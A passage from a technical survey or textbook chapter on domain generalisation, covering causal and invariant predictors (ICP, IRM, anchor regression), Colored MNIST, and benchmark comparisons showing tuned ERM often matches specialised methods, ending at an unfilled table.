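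Group DRO could not have done so with the original data, because the rule "not a fruit" is right in every training example and so fails on no group. If the data included labelled examples from a second category, such as four vegetables and a fruit, the rule would fail on that group, and both group DRO and ordinary upweighting could counter it by giving those examples more weight.

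## Whether these methods recover a causal predictor

Arjovsky and colleagues stated that the causal predictor has the lowest worst-case error over all valid interventions. The reason is easiest to see for squared loss. Suppose the label follows

$$Y = f(X_C) + \varepsilon$$

where $X_C$ are its direct causes and $\varepsilon$ is noise with mean zero and variance $v$. Now let an intervention set all the inputs, causes and effects alike, to fixed values $x$. The label still follows its equation, but its effects no longer contain any information about it. A predictor $g$ then has a mean squared error of

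$$\big(f(x_C) - g(x)\big)^2 + v$$

The causal predictor has an error of $v$ in every such environment. Any other predictor differs from it at some $x$, and has an error above $v$ when the inputs are set to that $x$. If the causal predictor is linear with weights $\gamma$, the error of a linear predictor with different weights $b$ exceeds $v$ by $((\gamma - b) \cdot x)^2$, which grows without limit as $x$ moves in the direction of $\gamma - b$.

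The argument needs three conditions. The first two, given by Nastl and Hardt (2024) in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, are that the inputs include all the direct causes of the label and that the new environment leaves the label's own equation unchanged. If a dataset records smoking but not air pollution, a smoker's risk of lung disease could differ between cities, and then no rule based on smoking would be stable. The third condition is that the interventions either cut the link between the label and its effects, as above, or shift the effects by an unlimited amount.

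Neither worst-case training nor alignment is designed to recover the causal predictor. In the two-environment regression, worst-case training relied heavily on $X_2$, and alignment discarded $X_1$. To find the causal predictor, a method has to compare how the label depends on the inputs across environments.

### Invariant causal prediction

Invariant causal prediction (ICP), which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) introduced in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, makes this comparison for every subset of the inputs. A subset $S$ passes if a single set of weights $\gamma$ satisfies

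$$Y^e = X^e_S\,\gamma + \varepsilon^e$$

in every environment $e$, with noise that is independent of $X^e_S$ and has the same distribution everywhere. The set of direct causes always satisfies this condition if no environment interferes with the label's equation. ICP tests each subset, keeps those that the data do not reject, and returns only the inputs that appear in all of them.

Taking the intersection of the sets that pass the test limits false discoveries. If the test wrongly rejects the true set of causes at most 5% of the time, that set passes with a probability of at least 95%. When it passes, every input in the intersection is a true cause.

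To see how this works, take a variant of the regression in which the noise in $Y$ has variance 10 in both environments and only the variance of $X_1$ changes, from 10 to 20:

| Inputs | First environment | Second environment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Variance of $Y$ is 20 | Variance of $Y$ is 30 | Rejected |
| $X_1$ | Weight 1, error 10 | Weight 1, error 10 | Kept |
| $X_2$ | Weight 20/21 | Weight 30/31 | Rejected |
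| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | Weights 1/11 and 10/11, error 10/11 | Weights 1/11 and 10/11, error 10/11 | Kept |

The intersection is $X_1$, the true cause. The pair also passes, because neither environment interferes with the equation for $X_2$.

If the environments changed the equation for $X_2$ and left $X_1$ alone, $Y$ would have the same distribution in both. The empty set would then pass and ICP would return nothing. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICP often returns nothing in practice, for example when the environments are too similar or a hidden variable affects both the label and its causes.

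Peters and colleagues applied the method to experiments in which biologists had disabled individual genes. The activity of one gene varied more in these experiments than in undisturbed cells, which ruled out the empty set of causes. The difference was no longer significant given the activity of a second gene, so that gene counted as a plausible cause.

ICP also has to test every subset of the inputs, and 20 inputs have about a million subsets. It is poorly suited to images, where the inputs are pixels and nobody would expect an individual pixel to be a cause. It fails on the original regression too, because the noise in $Y$ changes across environments there, so ICP rejects even $X_1$.

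### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) learns a representation instead of selecting inputs, and allows the amount of noise to vary. Arjovsky and colleagues look for a representation $\Phi$ on which one final rule $w$ is the best possible in every training environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{w'} R_e(w' \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every } e$$

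For squared loss and cross-entropy, the constraint means that the average label for a given value of the representation is the same in every environment where that value occurs.

This problem is hard to solve because each constraint contains an optimisation of its own. An obvious shortcut is to compute the best final rule in each environment and penalise its distance from $w$. But as the representation shrinks its use of $X_2$ towards zero, the best final rule compensates with an ever larger weight, so the penalty jumps at exactly the solution one wants. The practical version, IRMv1, avoids this by letting $\Phi$ produce the whole prediction and fixing the final rule as multiplication by 1:

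$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \left[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial R_e(w \cdot \Phi)}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

The penalty is zero if slightly rescaling all the predictions would not reduce the loss in any environment, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength.

For the rule $aX_1 + bX_2$ in the original regression, the derivative in the penalty is

$$-2\left\{ s\big[(a+b)(1-a-b) + b(1-b)\big] - b^2 \right\}$$

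The expression is zero at both $s = 10$ and $s = 20$ only if the bracket and $b^2$ are both zero, so $b = 0$ and $a$ is either 0 or 1. The rule with $a = 0$ always predicts zero and has the larger error, so IRM picks the causal rule, $a = 1$, using only two environments.

A finite penalty gives only an approximate answer. At $\lambda = 10{,}000$, the solution still puts a weight $b$ of about 0.12 on $X_2$. The penalty grows with the fourth power of $b$, so a small $b$ is barely penalised, and shrinking it tenfold requires a $\lambda$ roughly a thousand times as large.

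### Colored MNIST

The best-known evidence for IRM is Colored MNIST, where colour predicts the label better than shape in training but is usually wrong in the test environment. Arjovsky and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on images without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Ideal classifier based on shape | 75% | 75% |
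| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

IRM closes 86% of the gap between ERM and the ideal, without being told that colour is the problem.

However, the test environment helped to produce this result. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that the IRM network was selected from many with random settings because it had the highest worst-case accuracy across the training and test environments. The settings for ERM were arbitrary. When they repeated the experiment with random settings for both methods and squared loss, IRM still had a much lower test loss than ERM. But selecting the IRM network by its training objective would have produced one that did notably worse than always predicting zero. The 66.9% is therefore evidence that IRM can find a good solution, but it doesn't show that a practitioner could recognise that solution without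 test data.

### A predictor that passes the practical test but is not invariant

Kamath and colleagues also found a flaw in IRMv1 that would remain with unlimited data. They reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, shape and colour, and made the shape the better predictor. Shape matches the label 90% of the time everywhere. Colour matches 80% and 75% of the time in training and 10% in the test environment. Labels are $+1$ or $-1$, and the loss is half the squared error. The table gives the predictions for images whose shape indicates $+1$ (the signs are reversed for the others), with an unlimited penalty for IRMv1:

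| Method | Colour agrees with shape | Colour disagrees | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 relies on colour more than ERM does. Its penalty only measures whether rescaling all the predictions by the same factor would reduce the loss. Its predictions are slightly too confident when shape and colour agree and not confident enough when they disagree. These two errors cancel at every strength of the colour correlation, so the penalty is zero and adding training environments does not rule out this predictor. IRMv1 selects this predictor over the invariant one whenever the former has the lower average training loss, which happens when colour disagrees with the label in fewer than about 28% of training examples.

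In practice, the damage is smaller than the losses suggest. All three predictors classify by shape, so each is 90% accurate in every environment, and only their confidence is wrong. With ordinary neural networks on this version of Colored MNIST, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. The failure was clearer in a network that processed shape and colour separately.

Exact IRM can also fail, because there can be several invariant predictors and the one with the lowest training loss may not have the lowest worst-case loss. In one of Kamath and colleagues' examples, two inputs each predict the label by a fixed rule. The first always gives a loss of 0.47, while the loss from the second ranges from 0.455 to 0.50 depending on the environment. If the second gives the lower loss in every training environment, IRM selects it despite its higher worst-case loss.

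Sampling error also means that exact invariance rarely holds in practice. Kamath and colleagues took three environments from which IRM learns the right rule and changed the proportions by at most half a percentage point, as a finite sample might. After that change, the only predictor with zero penalty was one that predicted zero for every input. A moderate penalty can tolerate such noise, but nobody has a principled way to choose its strength.

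### How many environments are needed

IRM can combine several spurious features into one that looks stable. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse a model in which each feature is the label ($+1$ or $-1$) times a mean, plus Gaussian noise. The mean is fixed for core features and depends on the environment for spurious ones.

Suppose we have one core feature with mean 1 and two spurious features, the brightness and texture of the background. Their means are 2 and 1 in the first environment, and 1 and 2 in the second. Each feature's noise has variance 1. The best weight on either spurious feature changes between environments, which IRM needs in order to reject that feature. But the sum of the two has mean 3 and variance 2 in both environments, so its best weight is the same in both.

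A representation combining the core feature and this sum satisfies IRM's constraint exactly. Its error is about 1% in both training environments, compared with 16% for the core feature alone, so IRM selects it. In a new environment where both means change sign, to $-2$ and $-1$, its error is 93%, while the core feature's is still 16%. Adding a third training environment where both means are 2 would rule this representation out, because the sum's mean there would be 4 instead of 3.

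In general, such a combination has to satisfy one linear equation per environment, and it has one adjustable weight per spurious feature. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, linear IRM recovers the right predictor if there are more environments than spurious features. If there are at least as many spurious features as environments, a solution that uses the spurious features has a lower loss. With data from five hospitals, linear IRM can therefore handle at most four spurious features. Colored MNIST has one spurious feature and two training environments, which may be part of why IRM works there. An earlier theorem by Arjovsky and colleagues gives a sufficient number of environments that depends on the dimensions of the input and the representation. For 100 inputs and a representation of rank 50, it requires more than 52 environments.

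Some families of environments require far fewer training environments. Kamath and colleagues proved that almost any two are enough to identify everything invariant across the family if the inputs take finitely many values and their probabilities are a sufficiently smooth (analytic) function of some parameter. Their result is for exact IRM with unlimited data. Continuity alone isn't enough, because the probabilities could depend on the parameter differently outside the range seen in training.

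For nonlinear representations, having enough environments no longer guarantees a causal predictor. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the core features in the region where nearly all the training data lie and behaves like ERM everywhere else. With 100 spurious features and one choice of their constants, fewer than four in a million training examples fall outside that region, so the penalty is tiny. In a sufficiently different environment, nearly all the examples fall outside it, and the predictor does no better than ERM. The theorem proves that the objective permits this solution, but not that gradient descent would find such a contrived one.

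No method can reject a feature whose relation to the label is the same in every training environment. Suppose every training hospital uses the same scanner software, which marks suspicious scans in the same way. The mark may predict the label equally well at the next hospital, or that hospital may use different software, and the training data would be identical in either case. Kostin and colleagues note that no amount of source data can determine whether a set of features stays invariant in the target, so some knowledge of what will change is needed.

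### Limited shifts and anchor regression

If the changes to come are limited, the causal predictor may be too cautious. In the regression example with $s = 15$, suppose a new environment adds a constant shift $\delta$ to $X_2$, as a badly calibrated instrument might, but $X_2$ still responds to $Y$. The best weight on $X_2$ for a shift of that size is $15/(16 + \delta^2)$. These are the mean squared errors:

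| Shift in $X_2$ | Pooled rule | Causal rule | Best rule for this shift | Its weight on $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 15 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 15 | 15 | 8.0 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 89 | 15 | 13.1 | 0.13 |

The causal rule beats the pooled rule only when the shift is larger than 4, four times the standard deviation of the noise in $X_2$. Even when the shift is 10, giving $X_2$ a small weight is better than ignoring it.

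Anchor regression, the method of Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, covers this middle ground. An anchor $A$ is a variable that the other variables do not influence, such as the hospital or the year, and that makes the data vary. Let $P_A$ denote the part of a quantity that a linear regression on $A$ can predict. The method chooses the weights $b$ that minimise

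$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big((\text{Id} - P_A)(Y - X^\top b)\big)^2\Big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(P_A(Y - X^\top b)\big)^2\Big]$$

where $\text{Id}$ leaves a quantity unchanged. The first term is the error that the anchor cannot explain, and the second is the error that it can. With $\gamma = 1$ the two add up to the ordinary squared error, so the result is least squares. A larger $\gamma$ penalises errors that differ systematically between hospitals. As $\gamma$ grows, the solution approaches that of instrumental variables, an econometric method that recovers the causal weights if the anchor affects the label only through the inputs.

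In between, the solution minimises the worst-case error over shifts like those the anchor causes in training, up to a size set by $\gamma$. Suppose $X_2$ reads one unit too high at one training hospital and one unit too low at the other. With $s = 15$, anchor regression gives $X_2$ a weight of $15/(16 + \gamma)$. At $\gamma = 16$ this is the best rule for a shift of 4 units, four times as large as the shifts in training. The method takes little computation, since it amounts to least squares on transformed data. If the anchor affects the label directly, the predictions are still robust, but the weights no longer have a causal meaning.

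Anchor regression protects only against the kinds of shift that the anchor reveals. In the original two-environment regression, every variable has mean zero in both environments and only the variances differ. With the environment as the anchor, every rule's errors have the same mean in both environments, so the second term is always zero and anchor regression returns the pooled rule whatever the value of $\gamma$.

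### When the useful features are effects

In many tasks, the best features are effects of the label, as when doctors diagnose diseases from symptoms. If a digit's label is what the writer meant to write, every pixel in the image is an effect of the label, and a strictly causal predictor would have no features to use. For such tasks, the sensible goal is an invariant predictor rather than a causal one. In the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, the same core feature is optimal whether it causes the label or results from it.

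Kostin and colleagues illustrate the choice with two causes and two symptoms of skin cancer. The new patients have different skin tones, which changes how one symptom presents and may also affect the other. A model that uses only the two causes is stable. If the second symptom is unaffected, adding it keeps the model stable and can make it more accurate. When no hidden variable affects more than one observed variable, the most predictive stable set includes everything except the effects of the label that change and whatever those effects influence. Finding this set requires knowing both the causal graph and which equations will change.

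### Whether causal features transfer better in practice

Nastl and Hardt tested the idea on 16 tasks with tabular data, including predicting income, diabetes and hospital readmission. They used published research to sort the features by causal role. For diabetes, they classed education and former smoking as causal and high blood pressure as an effect. They classed obesity as only "arguably causal", since diabetes treatment can also lead to weight gain. They then trained many kinds of model on each set of features and tested them in environments such as other states or demographic groups.

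Models that used all the features had the highest accuracy, within the margin of error, in both the old and the new environments on all 16 tasks. Their accuracy usually fell no more between environments than the causal models' accuracy did, and on seven tasks it fell significantly less. Adding effects of the label to the causal features improved accuracy in new environments on all five tasks where the researchers had identified such effects. On the eight tasks with enough training environments, IRM and four related methods did no better than standard models trained on the arguably causal features. ICP found any causes on only one of the six tasks where the researchers tried it.

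The comparison partly reflects the number of features in each set. For hospital mortality, the causal set had 5 features out of 7,491, and on seven tasks the causal models did little more than predict the most common label. The arguably causal sets are a fairer test because they were much larger, with 15 of 23 features for income and 39 of 40 for sepsis, but they still did not beat the full set.

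Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that the assumptions of the theory did not hold in these data. On the three tasks with the largest gaps, many of the features classed as causal had the relations to the label that changed most between environments, while those of many other features hardly changed. In the income task, the unstable "causal" features included place of birth and race. Either the classification was wrong or unrecorded variables interfered, so the "causal" models were not using stable mechanisms.

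They also simulate a case in which the causal model wins. The label is $y = ax + s\,\mathbf{b}^\top\mathbf{r}$ plus noise of variance 1, where $x$ is the causal feature, $\mathbf{r}$ holds the other features, and $s$ changes from 1 in training to $-1$ in the test. If $\mathbf{b}^\top\mathbf{r}$ has variance $V$ and is independent of $x$, the model with all the features has a squared error of $1 + 4V$ in the test, and the causal model has $1 + V$. This is an odd example of non-causal features, because the formula, read as a structural equation, makes $\mathbf{r}$ a cause of $y$, and changing $s$ changes the label's own mechanism. The simulation shows the undisputed point that dropping a feature helps if its effect reverses.

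The two sides disagree less than it seems, because Nastl and Hardt do not reject the theory either. They conclude that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in such data. Moving one feature in or out of the causal sets almost never changed the outcome, so misclassifying a single feature does not explain their results. They also tried 500 random subsets of features per task, and none significantly outperformed the full set except in one task on students' test answers. This is limited evidence that no better subset exists, since even 23 features have more than eight million subsets. Still, if experts with access to the literature cannot pick out the stable features, a practitioner with similar data probably can't either.

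The datasets may not contain the kind of shift for which causal features are useful. Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) argue in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* that a benchmark can test for causal features only if the spurious correlations reverse or become much weaker in the new environment. The regression with shifts in $X_2$ shows why, because a test would favour the pooled rule up to a shift of 4. They add that in benchmarks with such a reversal, accuracy in the old environment is not strongly correlated with accuracy in the new one. A strong positive correlation is therefore a sign that a benchmark is unsuitable for testing causal features.

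Later results are mixed. *When Shift Happens* (2025) notes that standard models match or beat IRM and group DRO on real tabular data, where the inputs are mostly causes of the label, and finds a similar advantage for ERM-based methods on synthetic data. *CAFE* (2026), which uses an approximate causal graph to guide how it builds new features, is more favourable to causal methods. When the researchers perturbed the inputs without changing the causal mechanisms, its performance fell a quarter to a third as much as that of the best correlation-based methods. On census data from other states or a later year, it kept 91% to 95% of its original performance. In two of the three census tests, one of the rival methods did worse than the raw features. These results don't contradict Nastl and Hardt, because *CAFE* uses the graph only as a loose guide and compares ways of building features, rather than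 comparing a causal subset of features with the full set.

### Choosing between candidates with a few target labels

Kostin and colleagues give two reasons why ERM so often beats invariance methods: the source environments usually do not identify the stable features, and the stable features may predict poorly in the particular target. Both problems become easier with a few labelled examples from the target. Causal knowledge then only has to supply a list of candidate feature sets. Their procedure for linear regression trains one model per candidate set on the source, and uses the target examples as follows:

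1. Fit a model to half of the target examples alone, and discard every candidate whose predictions are too far from it. If none is left, use the target model.
2. Combine the remaining candidates into a weighted average that fits the other half well.
3. Discard the candidates that are too far from this average, and repeat the last two steps until nothing changes.

The first step protects against doing worse than training on the target alone. Whether the rest helps depends on how much the candidates differ in target error. With $M$ candidates and $n$ target examples, the best candidate's target error must be lower than the others' by roughly $\log M / n$, assuming plentiful source data and a limited change in the inputs. If the gap is much smaller, no algorithm can exploit it reliably. Picking the candidate with the lowest error on the target examples may require a gap of the order of $1/\sqrt{n}$,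 which is far larger when $n$ is large.

Large shifts make the choice easier because they widen the gap between the candidates' errors. If $X_2$ turns into pure noise in the regression example, the causal rule has an error of 15 and the pooled rule 55, and about twenty labelled examples would usually be enough to identify the better rule. If $X_2$ shifts by about 4, the two errors are nearly equal and identifying the better rule would take very many examples, but choosing the wrong one would barely increase the error.

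## Choosing a method and checking it on unseen environments

A practitioner can use a few labelled examples from the target to choose between two very different models. Without them, the practitioner has to judge methods by their results on other problems. The best evidence comes from benchmarks that give every method the same data and the same amount of tuning.

### The large comparisons

Most later work starts from a comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. Their benchmark, DomainBed, has seven image datasets, including Colored MNIST, the wildlife camera images and PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They held out one environment at a time, trained nine methods on the others and tried 20 random settings for each method. With three repetitions of the whole study, they trained 45,900 networks.

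ERM had an average accuracy of 67.0% in the hidden environments. CORAL did best with 67.2%, while DANN had 66.4%, IRM 66.0% and group DRO, with the environments as its groups, 65.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also compared ERM with the best published results on four datasets, and it beat them on all four, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS. They suspect that a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning explain this, and they note that other methods might benefit from the same techniques. Some methods that beat ERM in earlier studies were probably compared with a weak version of it.

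Koh and colleagues compared ERM with CORAL, IRM and group DRO on the real-world shifts in WILDS. When detecting toxic online comments, ERM had an average accuracy of 92.2% but a worst-group accuracy of only 56.0%. Even so, *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) cites both benchmarks as evidence that many specialised methods do not consistently beat ERM under fair conditions. It adds that combining several models often does.

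Later results on PACS look similar. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports 83.8% for ERM, 83.5% for CORAL, 81.4% for MMD and 81.1% for IRM. SAGM, which looks for solutions whose loss barely changes when the weights change slightly, reached 86.4%. But ERM's accuracy differs by 1.9 points between this paper and DomainBed, so a gap of that size can come from the set-up alone. *ERM++* (2023) beat the specialised methods of its time on DomainBed just by tuning ERM further.

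Specialised methods do better when the test data contain the same groups in different proportions. In *Change is Hard*, Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models, using 20 methods on 12 datasets. Without any group labels, ERM had an average worst-group accuracy of 59.9%, compared with 66.2% for the best method, which refits the last layer on balanced classes. All of that gain came from four datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA and two collections of chest X-rays. On the other eight, the method was 0.6 points worse than ERM on average. The paper found consistent gains over ERM only for spurious correlations and rare classes, with little improvement for rare attributes and none for attributes missing from the training data.

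In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ERM with eight specialised methods on data that combine several signals, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks on 95 tasks. The table shows average accuracies for ERM and three of the specialised methods. JAT uses gradient reversal, as DANN does. MOOSA adds training exercises such as predicting one signal from another, and MBCD transfers knowledge between the parts of the network that handle each signal. The last column shows the accuracy of a network trained on the target itself.

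| Task | ERM | JAT | MOOSA | MBCD | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen activities (video and sound) | 59.8% | 63.0% | 63.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by people, animals and cartoons (video and sound) | 68.9% | 69.8% | 71.0% | 70.2% | 92.8% |
| Motor faults | 69.9% | 70.9% | 78.2% | 69.1% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment | 65.6% | 66.1% | 66.6% | 62.3% | 75.2% |

MOOSA gained 8 points on motor faults, which is more than the marginal gains that Dong and colleagues conclude specialised methods offer. But rankings changed a lot between tasks. MBCD was the best method on kitchen activities but did worse than ERM on motor faults and sentiment.

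Large pretrained models raise the accuracy of every method. CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images, can classify a picture by comparing it with the written names of the classes. In *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025), CLIP averaged 70.3% on five DomainBed datasets without further training and 74.3% after training by ERM. The paper's own method, which merges models trained on different sources, reached 79.0%, so specialised methods can still have an advantage when the starting model is strong. That advantage may not carry over to another starting model, because *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) found that existing methods do worse on types of network they were not designed for.

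There is less evidence for language models. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers that detect malicious prompts from the internal features of language models. With features from Llama-3.1-8B, performance was 8.4 percentage points lower when the test prompts came from a dataset left out of training. The researchers tried seven standard remedies, including DANN and several kinds of reweighting. The effects ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7, though the researchers did not tune the remedies exhaustively.

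### Why ERM does so well

Relying on a spurious feature lowers accuracy only if that feature becomes less predictive of the label than the core feature. In Colored MNIST, the digit's shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time. If colour matched 80% of the labels in a new environment, a classifier that followed colour would still beat one that followed shape. A test would expose the reliance on colour only if colour matched fewer than 75% of the labels.

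Most benchmarks seem to contain only the milder kind of change. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models on shifted versions of standard image datasets, satellite images and other data. Models that were more accurate on familiar data were usually more accurate on the shifted data too. Where this holds, a model does well in a new environment by doing well in the old ones, which is what ERM trains it to do.

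*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) found this correlation in most of the leading benchmarks it examined. The correlation suggests that a benchmark is a poor test of robustness to spurious features, so the paper concludes that ERM's lead is an artefact of these datasets.

WILDS contains real shifts, so correlations may seldom reverse in practice. Qiao and Low suspect something similar, since they found no clear advantage over ERM on real data. Even so, a benchmark that represents ordinary shifts fairly can be useless to someone who expects a reversal. Reversals do happen, as they did in the COVID-19 X-rays, and *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) gives further examples.

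Averages can also hide failures caused by spurious correlations. If one model beats another by 15 points on half of the test images and loses by 5 on the other half, it is 5 points better overall. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searched standard test sets for subsets on which models that did better on familiar data did worse. Some of these subsets made up more than half of the test set. A search like this will always find a few such subsets by chance, so their size and the recognisable features their images share matter more than their existence.

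Another explanation is that pretraining already supplies the core features. CLIP classifies 96.1% of PACS images correctly without training on any of them. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), a linear classifier trained by pooled ERM on the features of a smaller CLIP model averaged 95.0% accuracy in the hidden PACS environments, about nine points higher than ERM in DomainBed. Extra information about the domains improved accuracy, but only barely with the largest models. Yang and colleagues also found that larger and more varied pretraining datasets consistently raised worst-group accuracy.

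However, a hidden environment in PACS may not be new to a pretrained model, because paintings, cartoons and sketches are common on the web. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) warns that pretrained weights can leak information about the test environment. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that such contamination often explains the apparent success of large models on these tasks. On the wildlife cameras, CLIP's accuracy without further training is only 34.4%. The survey *Generalizing vision-language models to novel domains* (2025) puts fully fine-tuned models at around 60% under large shifts.

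ERM can also fail to preserve good pretrained features. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) started from a medical imaging model whose features were stable across domains. Fine-tuning it with ERM gave significantly worse results on every dataset than the paper's method, which left the features frozen.

The last explanation concerns the training environments. Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, argue that ERM gets closer to the invariant predictor when these environments differ more. One of their examples resembles the two-environment regression, except that the noise in the label has a fixed variance $v$ and the noise in the spurious variable has a different variance in each environment. If the average of those variances is $\bar{c}$, pooled least squares gives the spurious variable a weight of

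$$\frac{v}{v + \bar{c}}$$

They set $v = 1$ and compare three environments that have variances of 1, 2 and 3 with thirty environments whose variances run from 1 to 30. The weight falls from 0.33 to 0.06. But thirty identical environments with a variance of 15.5 would also give 0.06, so in this example ERM benefits because the spurious variable is noisier on average, not because the environments differ.

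The same applies to their Colored MNIST experiment. They kept the training environment where the colour matched 90% of the labels, but replaced the one where it matched 80% with one where it matched 50%. In the pooled data, the colour is then right 70% of the time and the shape 75%, so the best pooled classifier follows the shape. All their experiments used synthetic data.

Anyone who can collect one more environment should therefore look for one where the suspected correlation is weak or reversed. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) tested this on Colored MNIST. The methods were still far less accurate in the reversed environment than elsewhere after adding an environment where colour predicted the label correctly 70% of the time, but adding one where colour usually predicted it wrongly nearly closed the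 gap.

These explanations suggest where specialised methods are worth trying. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues that methods which use group information are better suited to datasets such as Waterbirds, where the spurious signal is simple and changes strongly, than to DomainBed, where the changes are subtler. Even with a simple signal, these methods may have only a small advantage if ERM already does well. In one version of Colored MNIST, IRM beat ERM by 3 points with 500 training images (72% against 69%) and by 1 point with 2,000 (91% against 90%).

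### Choosing the settings

Every method has settings, such as the size of a penalty or the number of training steps, and someone has to choose them without knowing how the model will do in the target. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare three procedures:

1. **Mixed validation set.** Hold out 20% of each training environment, merge these parts and keep the model that is most accurate on them. This assumes that the target resembles the training mixture.
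2. **Held-out environment.** For each choice of settings, train one model per training environment, leaving that environment out, and average the models' accuracies on the environments they did not see. Then retrain on all the environments with the best settings. This assumes that the target and the training environments come from the same population of environments.
3. **Target data.** Keep the model that is most accurate on labelled examples from the target. This assumes that such examples exist and represent the conditions of use. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid way to compare methods that are supposed to work without target data.

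The choice of procedure made more difference than the choice of method. These are the average accuracies in the hidden environments, for all seven datasets and for Colored MNIST alone:

| Method | All: mixed set | All: held-out environment | All: target data | Colored MNIST: mixed set | Colored MNIST: held-out environment | Colored MNIST: target data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% | 52.0% | 34.2% | 58.5% |
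| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% | 51.8% | 36.3% | 70.2% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% | 51.8% | 42.6% | 63.4% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% | 51.5% | 29.0% | 58.3% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% | 52.0% | 32.2% | 61.2% |

IRM ranked eighth of the nine methods with a mixed validation set and second with target data. This improvement is due entirely to Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, ERM was 1.8 points ahead of IRM even when both used target data. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) advises against relying on averages across datasets, because they can hide differences like this one.

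The 52% is an average over three choices of hidden environment. When the reversed environment is hidden, the best pooled classifier predicts from colour and is 10% accurate there. When either of the others is hidden, the reversed environment is in the training data and roughly cancels the correlation, so the classifier predicts from shape and is 75% accurate. The average of 10%, 75% and 75% is 53%, close to what ERM achieved. A mixed validation set cannot improve on this, because using colour raises accuracy on it whenever it raises accuracy on the training data.

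Using a held-out environment did even worse, probably because Colored MNIST has so few environments. With only two training environments, holding one out leaves each trial model with just one to learn from, so IRM has no second environment to compare it with. If the correlation between colour and label reverses between the two, a model that has learned nothing beats one that has learned the colour, so the procedure favours settings that prevent learning. Leaving one out is much more reasonable with five or ten hospitals, since each trial model still has several to learn from.

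Overall accuracy is a poor criterion for choosing a model when the concern is a rare group. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) still uses it, on the grounds that nobody knows in practice exactly which shift will occur. Yang and colleagues compared several criteria for when to stop training against the best possible stopping point. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy lost 15.0 points of worst-group accuracy on average, and 31 points on one set of chest X-rays. Stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy lost only 1.8 points and needed no group labels.

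Worst-class accuracy does not always work, however. If both types of bird are equally common and the background matches 95% of each, a classifier that follows the background is 95% accurate on both classes and 0% accurate on the rare groups. Worst-group accuracy has a drawback too. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on the class where precision was worst. In a hospital, this could mean that a larger share of the patients flagged as ill are healthy.

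Unlabelled target data can help to estimate a model's accuracy on that data. In 2022, Baek, Jiang and colleagues found that when networks with higher accuracy on familiar data also have higher accuracy on shifted data, the rate at which two networks agree follows a similar pattern. Measuring agreement takes no labels, so it can be used to estimate target accuracy. But two networks that both classify images by their background will agree even when the background is misleading, so agreement is not a reliable way to detect a spurious feature they share.

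### From a situation to a method

The table gives a starting point for each situation. In every row, tuned pooled ERM is the baseline to beat.

| What is available | Method to try | Main assumption | Test that would expose a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
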